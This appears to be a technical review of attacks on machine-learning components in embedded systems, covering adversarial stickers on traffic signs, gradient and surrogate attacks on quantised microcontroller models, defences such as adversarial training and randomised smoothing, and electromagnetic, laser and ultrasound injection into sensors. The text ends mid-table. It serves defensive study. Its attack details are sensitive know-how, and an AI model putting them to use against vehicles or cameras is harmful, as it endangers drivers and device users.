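# Adversarial noise, interference and malicious manipulation of machine-learning components in hardware and embedded systems

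## Learned components in electronic systems and the ways they are disturbed

A learned component is a part of an electronic system whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than hand-written rules. Cars, cameras, radio receivers, medical devices and factory controllers now contain such components, and most do one narrow job, such as reading road signs, finding people in pictures, recognising irregular heartbeats or detecting unusual motor vibration. They run on ordinary electronics and are subject to the same faults, including noisy sensors, stray radio energy, unsteady supply voltages and memory that occasionally loses a bit. A further weakness, peculiar to trained models, is that a very small change to the input or to a few of the stored numbers can produce a confident wrong answer, and someone who knows the model can calculate such a change.

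Noise is random fluctuation that arises in the light, the sensor or the circuit. Interference is unwanted energy from other equipment, without any intent to harm. Manipulation is deliberate disturbance. The resulting error does not always reveal its cause. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, that a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same error in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

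### From road sign to brake

Traffic-sign readers are a useful example because many cars have one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered a windscreen camera that reads signs. The function is also regulated in the European Union, where approval authorities assess intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit, against a catalogue of each member state's speed-limit signs (European Union, 2023).

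Light from the sign passes through a lens onto an image sensor, a grid of light detectors that turn brightness into electric charge. An amplifier raises the resulting voltages, and a converter assigns each one to one of a fixed set of levels, commonly 256 (8 bits). Preprocessing software then corrects the colours, crops the picture and rescales the pixel values to the model's input range.

The model is usually a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives the running sum as z_{i+1} = w_i·x_i + z_i, starting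 from zero, where w_i is a weight and x_i is the corresponding input activation. Engineers call each such step a multiply-accumulate, and these steps take up most of the computing time. The last layer produces a score for each kind of sign, and the model's output is the kind with the highest score.

Training sets the weights before the network is used. The training program shows the network many labelled examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction by computing the gradient, a list of numbers giving how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient is also the attacker's main tool, because it can be computed for the pixels in the same way.

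In a small device, the arithmetic may run on a microcontroller, a low-power computer on one chip with its own processor, memory and connections to sensors and motors. Faster devices use an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip with many multiply-accumulate units working in parallel. To make the model fit, developers use quantisation, which stores weights and activations as small integers, usually of 8 or 4 bits, instead of the 16 or 32 bits normally used in training. A million weights take up four megabytes at 32 bits and one megabyte at 8.

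Finally, other software turns the winning score into a dashboard warning or a command to an actuator, a part such as a brake that converts commands into motion. Each stage of this path can fail by accident or be attacked in its own way.

| Stage | Noise and interference | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and lens | Dirt, glare, rain, faded paint | A printed sticker or poster with a calculated pattern |
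| Image sensor | Random arrival of light, heat, oncoming headlights | A laser or projector aimed at the camera |
| Amplifier and converter | Supply ripple, pick-up from motors and radios | Signal injection: energy that forces a false reading |
| Preprocessing | Rounding, late or missing frames | Altered firmware, or a disturbed clock that leaves the model with stale images |
| Weights in memory | Stray bit flips from radiation or weak cells | Flips in chosen bits, or a substitute model file |
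| Multiply-accumulate units | Timing errors from heat, ageing or voltage dips | A brief, well-timed jolt to the voltage or clock |
| Output | Near-ties between two classes | A forged message on the vehicle's network |
| Actuator | Wear, overheating, mechanical play | A compromised controller that overrides a correct decision |

How long an error lasts depends on where it enters. A bad pixel disappears with the next frame, and a single wrong multiplication usually does too. But a corrupted weight affects every later decision until something detects it or reloads the model, because these devices do not normally update their weights in use, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its partners.

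An error in the model's output also does not always cause the car to make an error. Wang and colleagues tested published sticker attacks, meant to hide signs from the classifier, on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack, vehicle and the stand-in model used to design the sticker. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. A likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. This makes a sign harder to hide, because the attack must succeed every time the camera might detect it, but makes a false sign easier to plant, because one success is enough. If the camera has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, a sticker that hides it 90% of the time will hide it all 20 times with a probability of only 12%, while a fake sign that fools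 the model 10% of the time will register at least once with a probability of 88%.

### What attackers want and where they stand

Lee and colleagues sort the aims of an attack by the usual categories of computer security. An attack violates integrity if it makes the sign reader give a wrong answer by altering inputs, weights or computations. It violates availability if the sign reader answers too late or not at all, and confidentiality if somebody obtains the user's data or the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, uses nearly the same list, with privacy in place of confidentiality. It also classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's abilities and knowledge.

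Availability is in some ways the least interesting of the three. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic faults in embedded models, notes that faults can make a device unresponsive but that cutting the power is generally simpler. Confidentiality matters to a device's safety because a thief can use a stolen model to learn how to fool it. A white-box attacker, who knows the model's structure and weights, can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows neither and has to experiment on the device or design the attack on a similar model, as in the test of the commercial cars.

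Attackers also differ in their access to the device. A nearby attacker can disturb it without touching it, using a printed sticker or a source of radio waves, sound or light, but is limited by range, aim and line of sight. An attacker who shares the hardware runs their own program or circuit on it. This happens in data centres that rent out FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer can rewire. Lee and colleagues describe circuits in these data centres that measure or disturb another user's power use. An attacker who holds the device can open it, probe its wires and point instruments at the chip. This attacker may well be the lawful owner, since a manufacturer that puts a valuable model into a camera or drone gives a copy to every customer.

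The last position is inside the supply chain, before the device reaches its user. An attacker there can tamper with training data, a model file, a software update or a chip design. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the sign reader could pass every test but misread any stop sign with a certain yellow square on it.

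The review by Lee and colleagues divides hardware threats by how much of the machine the defender can still trust. In the first case, the defender can trust the chip, but the attacker can reach off-chip parts, mainly the separate memory that holds the weights and the wires, or bus, that connect it to the accelerator. The bus carries both data and addresses, and an attacker with a probe can read or alter either. An attacker can sometimes flip bits in the memory without physical access, by running a program on the same machine. Stacking the memory inside the same package as the processor removes the exposed wires.

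In the second case, the attacker reaches the on-chip structures by measuring what leaks out of them or by disturbing their power, clock or circuits. The third case is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to the chip during design or manufacture, so the defender cannot assume that the chip matches its intended design.

One attack can also make another possible. The review describes an attack on a commercial accelerator for small devices in which researchers chilled the host computer's memory so that its contents would survive a restart, read out the model's structure and weights, corrected the bit errors and rebuilt a working model. This was an off-chip attack on confidentiality by someone holding the device. It gave a black-box attacker white-box knowledge of the model, and the attacker could then prepare an adversarial sticker for every other unit of the same product.

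### Why an accelerator is not a cipher chip

Much of the knowledge about attacking chips comes from cryptography, where the target is a secret key. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emission vary with the data it handles, and this leakage, called a side channel, can reveal the key. Accelerators leak in the same way, but Lee and colleagues give several reasons why they are harder to read. Many units multiply at once, so a probe picks up a blend of their signals. The chip follows a fixed schedule with no branches that depend on the data, so the timing of single operations reveals very little. The secret is also far larger, since a key has 128 or 256 bits, while ResNet-18, a modest-sized image classifier, has more than 11 million weights. Finally, ciphers are public standards, but an attacker may have to find out what kind of network is running before starting on its weights.

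However, the regular data flow also helps attackers. An accelerator writes one layer's output to memory and then reads it back as the next layer's input. Anyone who can watch the addresses on the bus can see where each layer begins and ends and how big it is, and can work out the network's structure without learning any weights.

Qaiss and colleagues used simulations to compare how hard it is to extract neural networks and cipher keys with correlation power analysis. For each guess at a secret value, the attacker predicts how power use would vary over many known inputs, then keeps the guess whose prediction best fits the recorded power use. Each recorded run is one trace. Without measurement noise, fewer than ten traces were enough to recover the key of AES, the standard cipher. Copying an eight-layer network just well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces, an 11-layer network took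 20,000, and for ResNet-18 even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difficulty to data becoming more alike as they pass through the layers, which leaves less variation to correlate with, and to rounding in floating-point sums, which makes different guesses for a weight indistinguishable.

These figures are reassuring about wholesale theft through this one channel, and I would not stretch them further than that.

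*Kraken* (2026) argues that an attacker does not always need all the weights. It also reports detecting leakage from a language model on a consumer graphics card in the far field, beyond the immediate surroundings of the chip. Detecting leakage is far from recovering a model, but it weakens the assumption that side-channel attacks require physical possession of the device. An approximate copy can also be enough to design adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

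### Random and chosen disturbance

Neural networks cope well with random error, but this does not mean they can cope with attacks. Consider a single unit with 10,000 inputs, about as many as the pixels in a 100 by 100 grey picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Half its weights are +1 and half are −1. Every input is then moved up or down by ε = 0.01, which is about two and a half levels of an 8-bit camera. If the directions are random and independent, the unit's weighted sum typically changes by about 1, but an attacker who chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight can change it by 100.

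If each input moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum shifts by about √n·ε = 100 × 0.01 = 1. An attacker can instead raise every input with weight +1 and lower every input with weight −1, so that all the changes add up and the sum shifts by n·ε = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This shift is a hundred times larger, although no pixel has moved further. Random noise would produce the same pattern with a probability of 1 in 2^10,000.

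If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum typically has a size of about 29, so the random shift hardly matters and the chosen shift of 100 can overwhelm the signal. The attacker does not need the whole budget. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for reversing the sign of a sum s, which requires moving each input by 2|s| divided by the total size of the weights. Here that is 58/10,000, or roughly one and a half camera levels per pixel.

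The linear argument goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that it explains the weakness of whole networks. It is only a guide for a full network, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the simple explanation. Random noise is still much less effective than a chosen disturbance. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that, for an input with n values, random noise must be about √n times larger than the smallest chosen disturbance to change the answer, provided that the boundary between classes curves only gently. Tests on the deep networks of the time agreed closely with this result. The paper also showed that an attacker who can choose freely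 within a random 1% of the possible directions needs a disturbance only ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see.

A component that tolerates random errors is not necessarily resistant to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and found that an ordinary network misread 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

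Small random errors in the weights also rarely matter inside the chip, and designers of approximate and analogue hardware rely on this. A single bit flip in a floating-point number can be an exception, depending on which bit it changes. An attacker can still do harm but, as Lee and colleagues observe, has to calculate which faults to cause, because random ones are rarely effective.

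## Adversarial noise in the input of small and quantised models

For a single unit, the sign of each weight gives the best direction to move each input. In a network with many layers, no single set of weights gives these directions, so the attacker has to compute them. They feed in a picture and calculate the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. They then apply the chain rule backwards through the layers to find how much L would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter.

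### Following the gradient

The simplest attack takes one step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input (one slope per pixel), and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel. Because the formula keeps only the sign of each slope, every pixel value rises or falls by exactly ε. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Earlier attacks used slower searches. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small to see could make image classifiers fail, and Biggio and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past a detector.

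A single step relies on slopes measured at the starting point, and these change as the picture moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and measures the slopes afresh each time:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)))

The step size α is a fraction of ε. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and keeps all pixels within the valid brightness range. Attackers usually start at a random point within ε of the original input and repeat the run several times, because a single run can get stuck.

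PGD's extra steps may add little on very small networks. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked compact networks that use brain waves from 22 scalp electrodes to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. Their PGD took 20 steps of ε/4 from each of five random starts. It lowered one network's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points more than FGSM did at the smallest budget, and by 0.93 points more at a budget ten times larger.

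The budget in both formulas above limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. A budget can instead limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few values or a small change to all of them. Results under one norm do not convert directly into results under the other.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who does not know a model's weights can compute adversarial examples on a different model, called a surrogate, and many of them will also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed this transfer between separately trained networks, and in 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found it between quite different kinds of model. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task on similar data draw similar boundaries between the classes.

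In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) describe a surrogate-based attack on a model running on a microcontroller. The attacker has temporary possession of the device, feeds it digital pictures in place of the camera's, and sees only the final answer, for instance from an output pin that goes high when the model detects a person. The attacker records the answers for 50,000 pictures and trains a surrogate model on the pictures and answers. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the surrogates agreed with the target on about 83% of pictures. PGD examples computed on the surrogate, with ε set to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, cut the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

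Other attacks use no surrogate and query the target model for every picture they alter. Some need the model's scores. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) raises and lowers one input value by a small amount h and estimates the slope of the output f as (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/2h. The Square attack adds random coloured squares and keeps those that make the model's answer worse. Others need only the model's final answer. The Boundary attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original picture. GeoDA estimates the direction of that boundary and crosses it by the shortest route.

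Huckelberry and colleagues calculated that, on the slowest of three microcontroller boards, collecting query answers for the surrogate would take 3.4 hours, while the Square attack would take at least 68 hours. The attacker can also reuse the surrogate for any number of later pictures.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

Each integer in a quantised model stands for a multiple of some step size. At every layer, the device rounds each activation to the nearest step and clips values outside the integer range to the nearest limit. Rounding erases a small change to an activation unless the change pushes the value across the midpoint between two steps, in which case it becomes a whole step.

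The two effects cancel when averaged over many inputs. In the earlier example, a unit has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and an attacker shifts the sum by 100 by moving each input 0.01 in the worst direction. Rounding the inputs to 4 bits gives 16 levels spaced 1/15 (about 0.067) apart, so the attacker's change is 15% of a step. If the inputs lie evenly between the levels, about 1,500 of them cross a midpoint and move by a full step. This shifts the sum by 1,500 × 1/15 = 100, the same as without rounding. The shift typically varies by only two or three from one picture to the next.

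Real inputs are not always spread evenly between quantisation levels. At 4 bits, a black pixel is exactly on the lowest level and would have to rise by 0.033 to reach the first midpoint, so a change of 0.01 to a black background has no effect. Clipping similarly absorbs changes, because an activation already at its upper limit cannot go higher. However, a white-box attacker can look for inputs just below a midpoint, where rounding turns a change of 0.001 into one of 0.067.

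*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, is more pessimistic. It argues that the perturbation and the rounding error reinforce each other at each layer, so that a small disturbance can grow into a serious failure. This is possible, but the survey argues from the mechanism and offers no measurements. Rounding errors unrelated to the attack should behave like random noise and largely cancel out.

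### Why quantised models can look robust

Quantisation hinders gradient-based attacks more than it protects the model from adversarial examples. A quantised model's output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero on the flat part of each step and undefined at the edge. An attack that follows gradients gets no guidance and fails, although adversarial examples may lie very close to the input. Researchers call this gradient masking.

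The measurements by Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, show it clearly. They built three image models to the specification of a standard benchmark for microcontrollers, in 32-bit floating-point, 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and tried ten attacks on them. Before any attack the CIFAR-10 model scored 88.3% in floating point and 87.5% at 8 bits. These are the accuracies that remained under four attacks that only query the model:

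| Attack | What the attacker sees | Floating-point model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, given the floating-point model's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square (L∞) | Scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | Final answer | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Final answer | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

The ZOO attack failed when run directly on the 8-bit model, but the examples it produced against the floating-point model more than halved the 8-bit model's accuracy. The direct attack probably failed because 88% of the slopes it estimated were exactly zero, compared with 70% for the floating-point model.

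The two attacks that use only the model's final answers had no such difficulty when aimed directly at the 8-bit model, but they made larger changes to the input. The Boundary attack's average L2 distance rose from 0.19 to 1.38. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation moves the class boundary further from the typical image. That may be partly true, but an attack finds only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and a search that works badly on the quantised model's step-like outputs will also produce a large value.

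Their results on transfer vary just as much with the attack. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, reduced the floating-point model's accuracy to 6.6%, but the same examples left the 8-bit model with 78.4%. With AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, the figures were 7.1% and 9.8%. This is probably because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where a slight shift from rounding can undo the error, while the AutoAttack examples had about twice the L2 size and lay further inside the wrong class. An attacker who can make larger changes to the input would therefore choose an attack like AutoAttack.

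A fair test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Adapting an attack to quantisation is simple. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as leaving values unchanged in the backward pass, so gradients can pass through it.

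Rehman and Shafique attacked simulated 8-bit models whose gradients they could compute, and the advantage of quantisation disappeared. Their floating-point brain-wave network scored 57.4% without an attack and 22.8% under PGD. Two 8-bit versions, one quantised after training and one trained with the rounding in place, fell to 22.6% and 22.5%. Guessing among the four possible movements would score 25%. Adversarial examples computed on the floating-point network were almost as damaging to the 8-bit ones, and vice versa. They checked the simulation on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer considerably more powerful than a microcontroller. Its predictions on the attacked inputs matched the simulated ones in 98% of cases for this network and 95% for a second one.

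This result disagrees with Costa and Pinto, who concluded that adversarial examples transfer poorly to quantised models, partly because the gradients of the floating-point and quantised versions point in different directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, they measured 0.00 between the two versions for two of their three models. Rehman and Shafique measured 0.998. The tasks and quantisation methods differ, but the zeros are questionable. Costa and Pinto found them even for 16-bit models, where rounding changes the values very little, and their own PGD examples for CIFAR-10 worked equally well on the floating-point and 16-bit versions. Rehman and Shafique's newer result is more plausible for attacks with a reasonable budget, although it covers only two small networks and one kind of signal.

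Huckelberry and colleagues also found good transfer, but went further and concluded from it that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Their own figures do not support this. The 8-bit model lost 47.3 percentage points and its floating-point twin lost 44.6, a small difference. They base the claim on comparisons with other attacks, using results copied from Costa and Pinto. The Square attack in that comparison changed each value by at most about 0.01, while their attack could change it by up to 0.03.

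Removing weights, another common way to shrink a model, does not help much either. With half its weights removed, the brain-wave network was just as vulnerable to direct attack, and transferred examples lost only 4% to 7% of their effect. With 70% removed, its accuracy under attack was 24.0%, the highest of all the versions, but the removal had already cut its accuracy without any attack to 26.0%.

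Measurements below 8 bits are scarcer. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested patch attacks, which can change a small area of the input by any amount, on models at 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. Even with the training method the paper proposes for such models, 23.7% of the attacks succeeded at 2 bits. Coarse rounding alone does not defend against a patch, because the patch's changes span many rounding steps.

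### Printed patches and altered signs

Physical attacks use a conspicuous pattern printed on a sticker or poster, because an attacker at the roadside cannot adjust each pixel of a moving car's camera image by two brightness levels. The pattern must keep working as distance, angle and light change, so the attacker simulates many of these conditions and adjusts the pattern to raise the model's average loss over all of them. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

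*Rogue Signs* (2018) reported that the researchers' own sign-recognition software mistook altered advertisements and logos for traffic signs in over 95% of video frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs designed without access to the car's model.

Wang and colleagues tested sticker attacks on commercial cars and reported at the NDSS security conference in 2025 that nearly all of the attacks failed, a lower success rate than academic results had suggested. Much of the gap arises because the cars keep detected signs in memory, while academic tests usually count success frame by frame. The stickers also had to transfer to commercial models whose structure only the manufacturers know.

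*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the NDSS study, planted false signs instead. The cars' memory makes this easier. The study used a text-to-image model to produce pictures that look like a logo or graffiti to people but that a sign reader classifies as a stop sign or speed limit. The method steers the image generator towards whatever the sign reader responds to, and away from readable letters and numbers, which would let people recognise the picture as a sign. An earlier attack of this type left so much of the real sign visible that 68% of the people asked recognised it as one.

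The new pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time across different distances, angles and lighting conditions, and 97% of the time against the sign readers of two leading car brands. In a driving simulator, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run. The tests covered only two brands and two types of sign, and nobody has reported an emergency stop by a real car in them. Still, the 97% success rate makes it difficult to treat the NDSS result as evidence that commercial sign readers are safe.

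Whether a planted sign leads to a dangerous manoeuvre depends on the rest of the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks, including those that force false readings into the sensor itself, and traced how errors pass through a vehicle's software. An error has to outweigh the other sensors' readings when the software combines them, and it often has to last for many frames before the planner reacts. Object tracking can help the attacker by bridging the frames in which the attack fails.

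Defences against patches have had much less testing on real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains small classifiers with the help of a large model that links pictures and text. The researchers stuck two paper bars on a real 35 speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface, then photographed it from four distances and showed the pictures to four networks. The defence raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16. The sample is small, and the furthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The researchers also made the patches for other, fixed models, and the defended networks have yet to be tested against an adaptive attack.

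### Adversarial training

The best-established defence puts adversarial examples into the training data. Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017, as a minimum over a maximum:

min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(w; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, that searches for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss on each training picture x with label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights w on the altered pictures. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as normal training. This suits a small device because the manufacturer does all the extra computation in advance, and the finished model has the same size and speed as before.

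Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Costa and Pinto's tests, it reduced the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model from 87.5% to 81.8%, and that of a model that recognises four classes of coffee-plant disease from 97.0% to 96.0%. A third model, which only decides whether a person is in the picture, dropped from 91.0% to 78.5%, more than doubling its errors. A product would make these extra errors in normal use to resist an attack that may never happen. This is probably a bad trade-off for a doorbell, and it would need a strong justification for a vehicle.

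The protection survived quantisation, so developers can train in floating point and convert the model afterwards. However, GeoDA still reduced the trained 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 13.0%, the same as for the model without this training, although it had to make changes about two and a half times as large. The training pushes the class boundary outwards, but an attacker who can make larger changes can still cross it. The Boundary attack left the same trained model with 79.5% accuracy, so a tester who ran only that attack would have badly overestimated the defence.

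Costa and Pinto also tested filters that clean the image before the model sees it, for instance by reducing the number of colours or smoothing. These removed small perturbations very well, but the adversarial examples came from attacks on the unprotected models. An attacker who accounts for the filter when computing the perturbation might do much better. Filters also use memory and time on the device. One of them, which uses a second neural network to redraw the image, was so demanding that Costa and Pinto could evaluate it only on the smallest images.

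### Randomised smoothing

All the results so far depend on the attacks that somebody thought of trying. A certified defence gives a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing is the most general method. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each one, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. If the winning class would come up with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

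R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a probability of 90% gives 1.28. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it also covers an 8-bit model, provided the device adds the noise before it rounds. It does require noise of a known distribution, which the natural noise of analogue chips does not automatically have.

The guarantee covers only small changes. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 90%, R is 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this allows a change of about one and a half brightness levels per value, while the model must tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 64 levels. The noise also lowers accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved this bound in 2019, tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The classifiers got 67% of the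 pictures right with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, they could certify a correct answer up to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures.

The device also has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. If 100 copies all receive the same label, the device can establish with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 93%, which limits R to 1.5σ. With 100,000 matching copies, the limit rises to about 3.8σ. The slowest board in the tests by Huckelberry and colleagues needs about a quarter of a second to classify one CIFAR-10 picture, so 100 copies would take it 24 seconds and 100,000 nearly seven hours. A larger chip can process copies in parallel, but a sign reader that has to answer several times a second on a microcontroller cannot use the method as it stands.

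The certificate would not cover a sticker either. Turning a single value from black to white already changes the input by 1.0 in the L2 norm, three times the radius in the example, and a patch over a fifth of a sign changes thousands of values.

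## Signals injected into cameras, motion sensors and lidar

Signal injection changes a sensor's reading by forcing in energy that the sensor was not meant to measure. The model then receives a false image, or data showing a movement or touch that never happened. The scene itself is unchanged, unlike in a sticker attack, where the camera correctly records an altered scene.

*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides out-of-band energy into two types. Out-of-range energy is the physical kind that the sensor measures, but it is too strong or changes too fast, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. Cross-field energy is a different physical kind, such as light that moves a microphone's membrane or radio waves that a camera cable picks up.

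### From unwanted energy to a plausible reading

Every wire and circuit track acts as an antenna through which radio waves can enter the circuit. It picks them up best when its length is close to a quarter of the wavelength. Similarly, a small mechanical part responds most strongly to sound at its resonant frequency, the frequency at which it naturally vibrates. Attackers usually have to find the right frequency by trying many on an identical device.

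The result inside the circuit is a fast oscillation with an average of zero, which would not disturb a slow sensor much. An amplifier can turn it into a steady error. A perfect amplifier only multiplies its input x by a constant, but a real one also adds a small curved term:

output = a₁x + a₂x²

If x is a wave A·sin(ωt), its square equals A²/2 plus an oscillation at twice the original frequency. A later filter removes the oscillations, but the constant part, a₂A²/2, remains. Engineers call this rectification. With a₂ = 0.1 per volt and an injected wave of 1 volt, the offset is 0.05 volts. If a temperature sensor outputs 10 millivolts per degree, this offset would raise its reading by five degrees. The attacker can make the false reading rise and fall by varying the wave's strength.

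An attacker can also exploit aliasing, in which the converter records a fast vibration as a slow one. Suppose a vibration sensor on a motor takes 1,000 readings a second and is shaken at 5,003 Hz. Between two readings, the vibration completes 5.003 cycles. The five whole cycles bring it back to where it started, so the converter registers only the extra 0.003 of a cycle. These fractions add up to a full cycle after about 333 readings, or a third of a second, so the recorded signal is a smooth 3 Hz wave. In general, a vibration of frequency f sampled f_s times a second appears at |f − k·f_s|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/f_s. Here that is |5,003 − 5 × 1,000| = 3 Hz.

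Software cannot filter out the false wave, because its samples are identical to those from a real 3 Hz movement. An analogue filter in front of the converter can weaken the fast vibration, but a simple one with a 500 Hz cutoff still passes about 10% of the amplitude at 5,003 Hz, so a strong enough signal gets through.

These errors can also occur without an attacker. Developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors mounted at certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because of resonances in the system around them.

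Voice assistants were an early target. Researchers encoded spoken commands in ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and the microphone's amplifier turned them back into ordinary speech by rectification. Others encoded the commands in a laser beam, whose varying intensity heated the microphone's membrane and made it move. The longest reported ranges are about 20 metres for ultrasound and 25 metres for light.

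### Electromagnetic attacks on cameras

How precisely an attacker can alter a picture depends on how the image sensor reads it out. A CCD (charge-coupled device) moves the charge of each pixel in turn to a shared analogue output circuit, so an attacker can alter a chosen pixel by changing the injected signal at the right moment. CMOS sensors read out whole rows and are harder to control. They have almost entirely replaced CCDs in phones, cars and security cameras, but CCDs remain common in medicine, industrial inspection and astronomy.

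Köhler, Baker and Martinovic were the first to make fine, controlled changes to CCD images with electromagnetic waves (*Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, 2021). The changes could disrupt barcode reading, but people could see them only in dark scenes.

In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inserted grey or coloured pictures into camera images under normal lighting. An unmodulated wave produces stripes by aliasing. If the aliased wave repeats 300 times a second and the camera takes 30 frames a second, each frame shows ten horizontal stripes. When the wave's frequency is an exact multiple of the converter's sampling rate, the stripes disappear and the whole frame becomes evenly brighter or darker. Varying the strength of such a wave in step with the readout draws a shape. Colour is possible because neighbouring pixels sit behind red, green and blue filters.

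The attack worked on all 15 commercial CCD cameras tested. It made vision software detect cancer patterns, forest fires and road objects that did not exist, and read false QR codes. The attacker must know the camera model and may have to practise on a similar camera. Ren and colleagues imagine an attacker placing a disguised transmitter beside an unattended camera, or using more powerful equipment from further away.

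Attacks on CMOS cameras are cruder but may still be enough to fool an object detector. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) disturbed the transmission of the image from the sensor to the processor. When a row of pixels is lost, the software assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, and a coloured band appears. The attack worked on eight camera systems in their original housings from up to 30 centimetres away. A single band could hide, create or alter objects with a success rate of up to 98.5%, and people with a rate of up to 80.4%. Typical rates were presumably lower.

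Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found a different effect, in which transparent red, green and blue stripes cover the picture but no rows are lost. They placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable connecting a CMOS sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The camera filmed 93 street scenes shown on a screen, and they ran six object detectors on the pictures to find people, vehicles and traffic lights.

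| Detector | Share of objects found without attack | Share found under attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (nano) | 71.9% | 51.3% |
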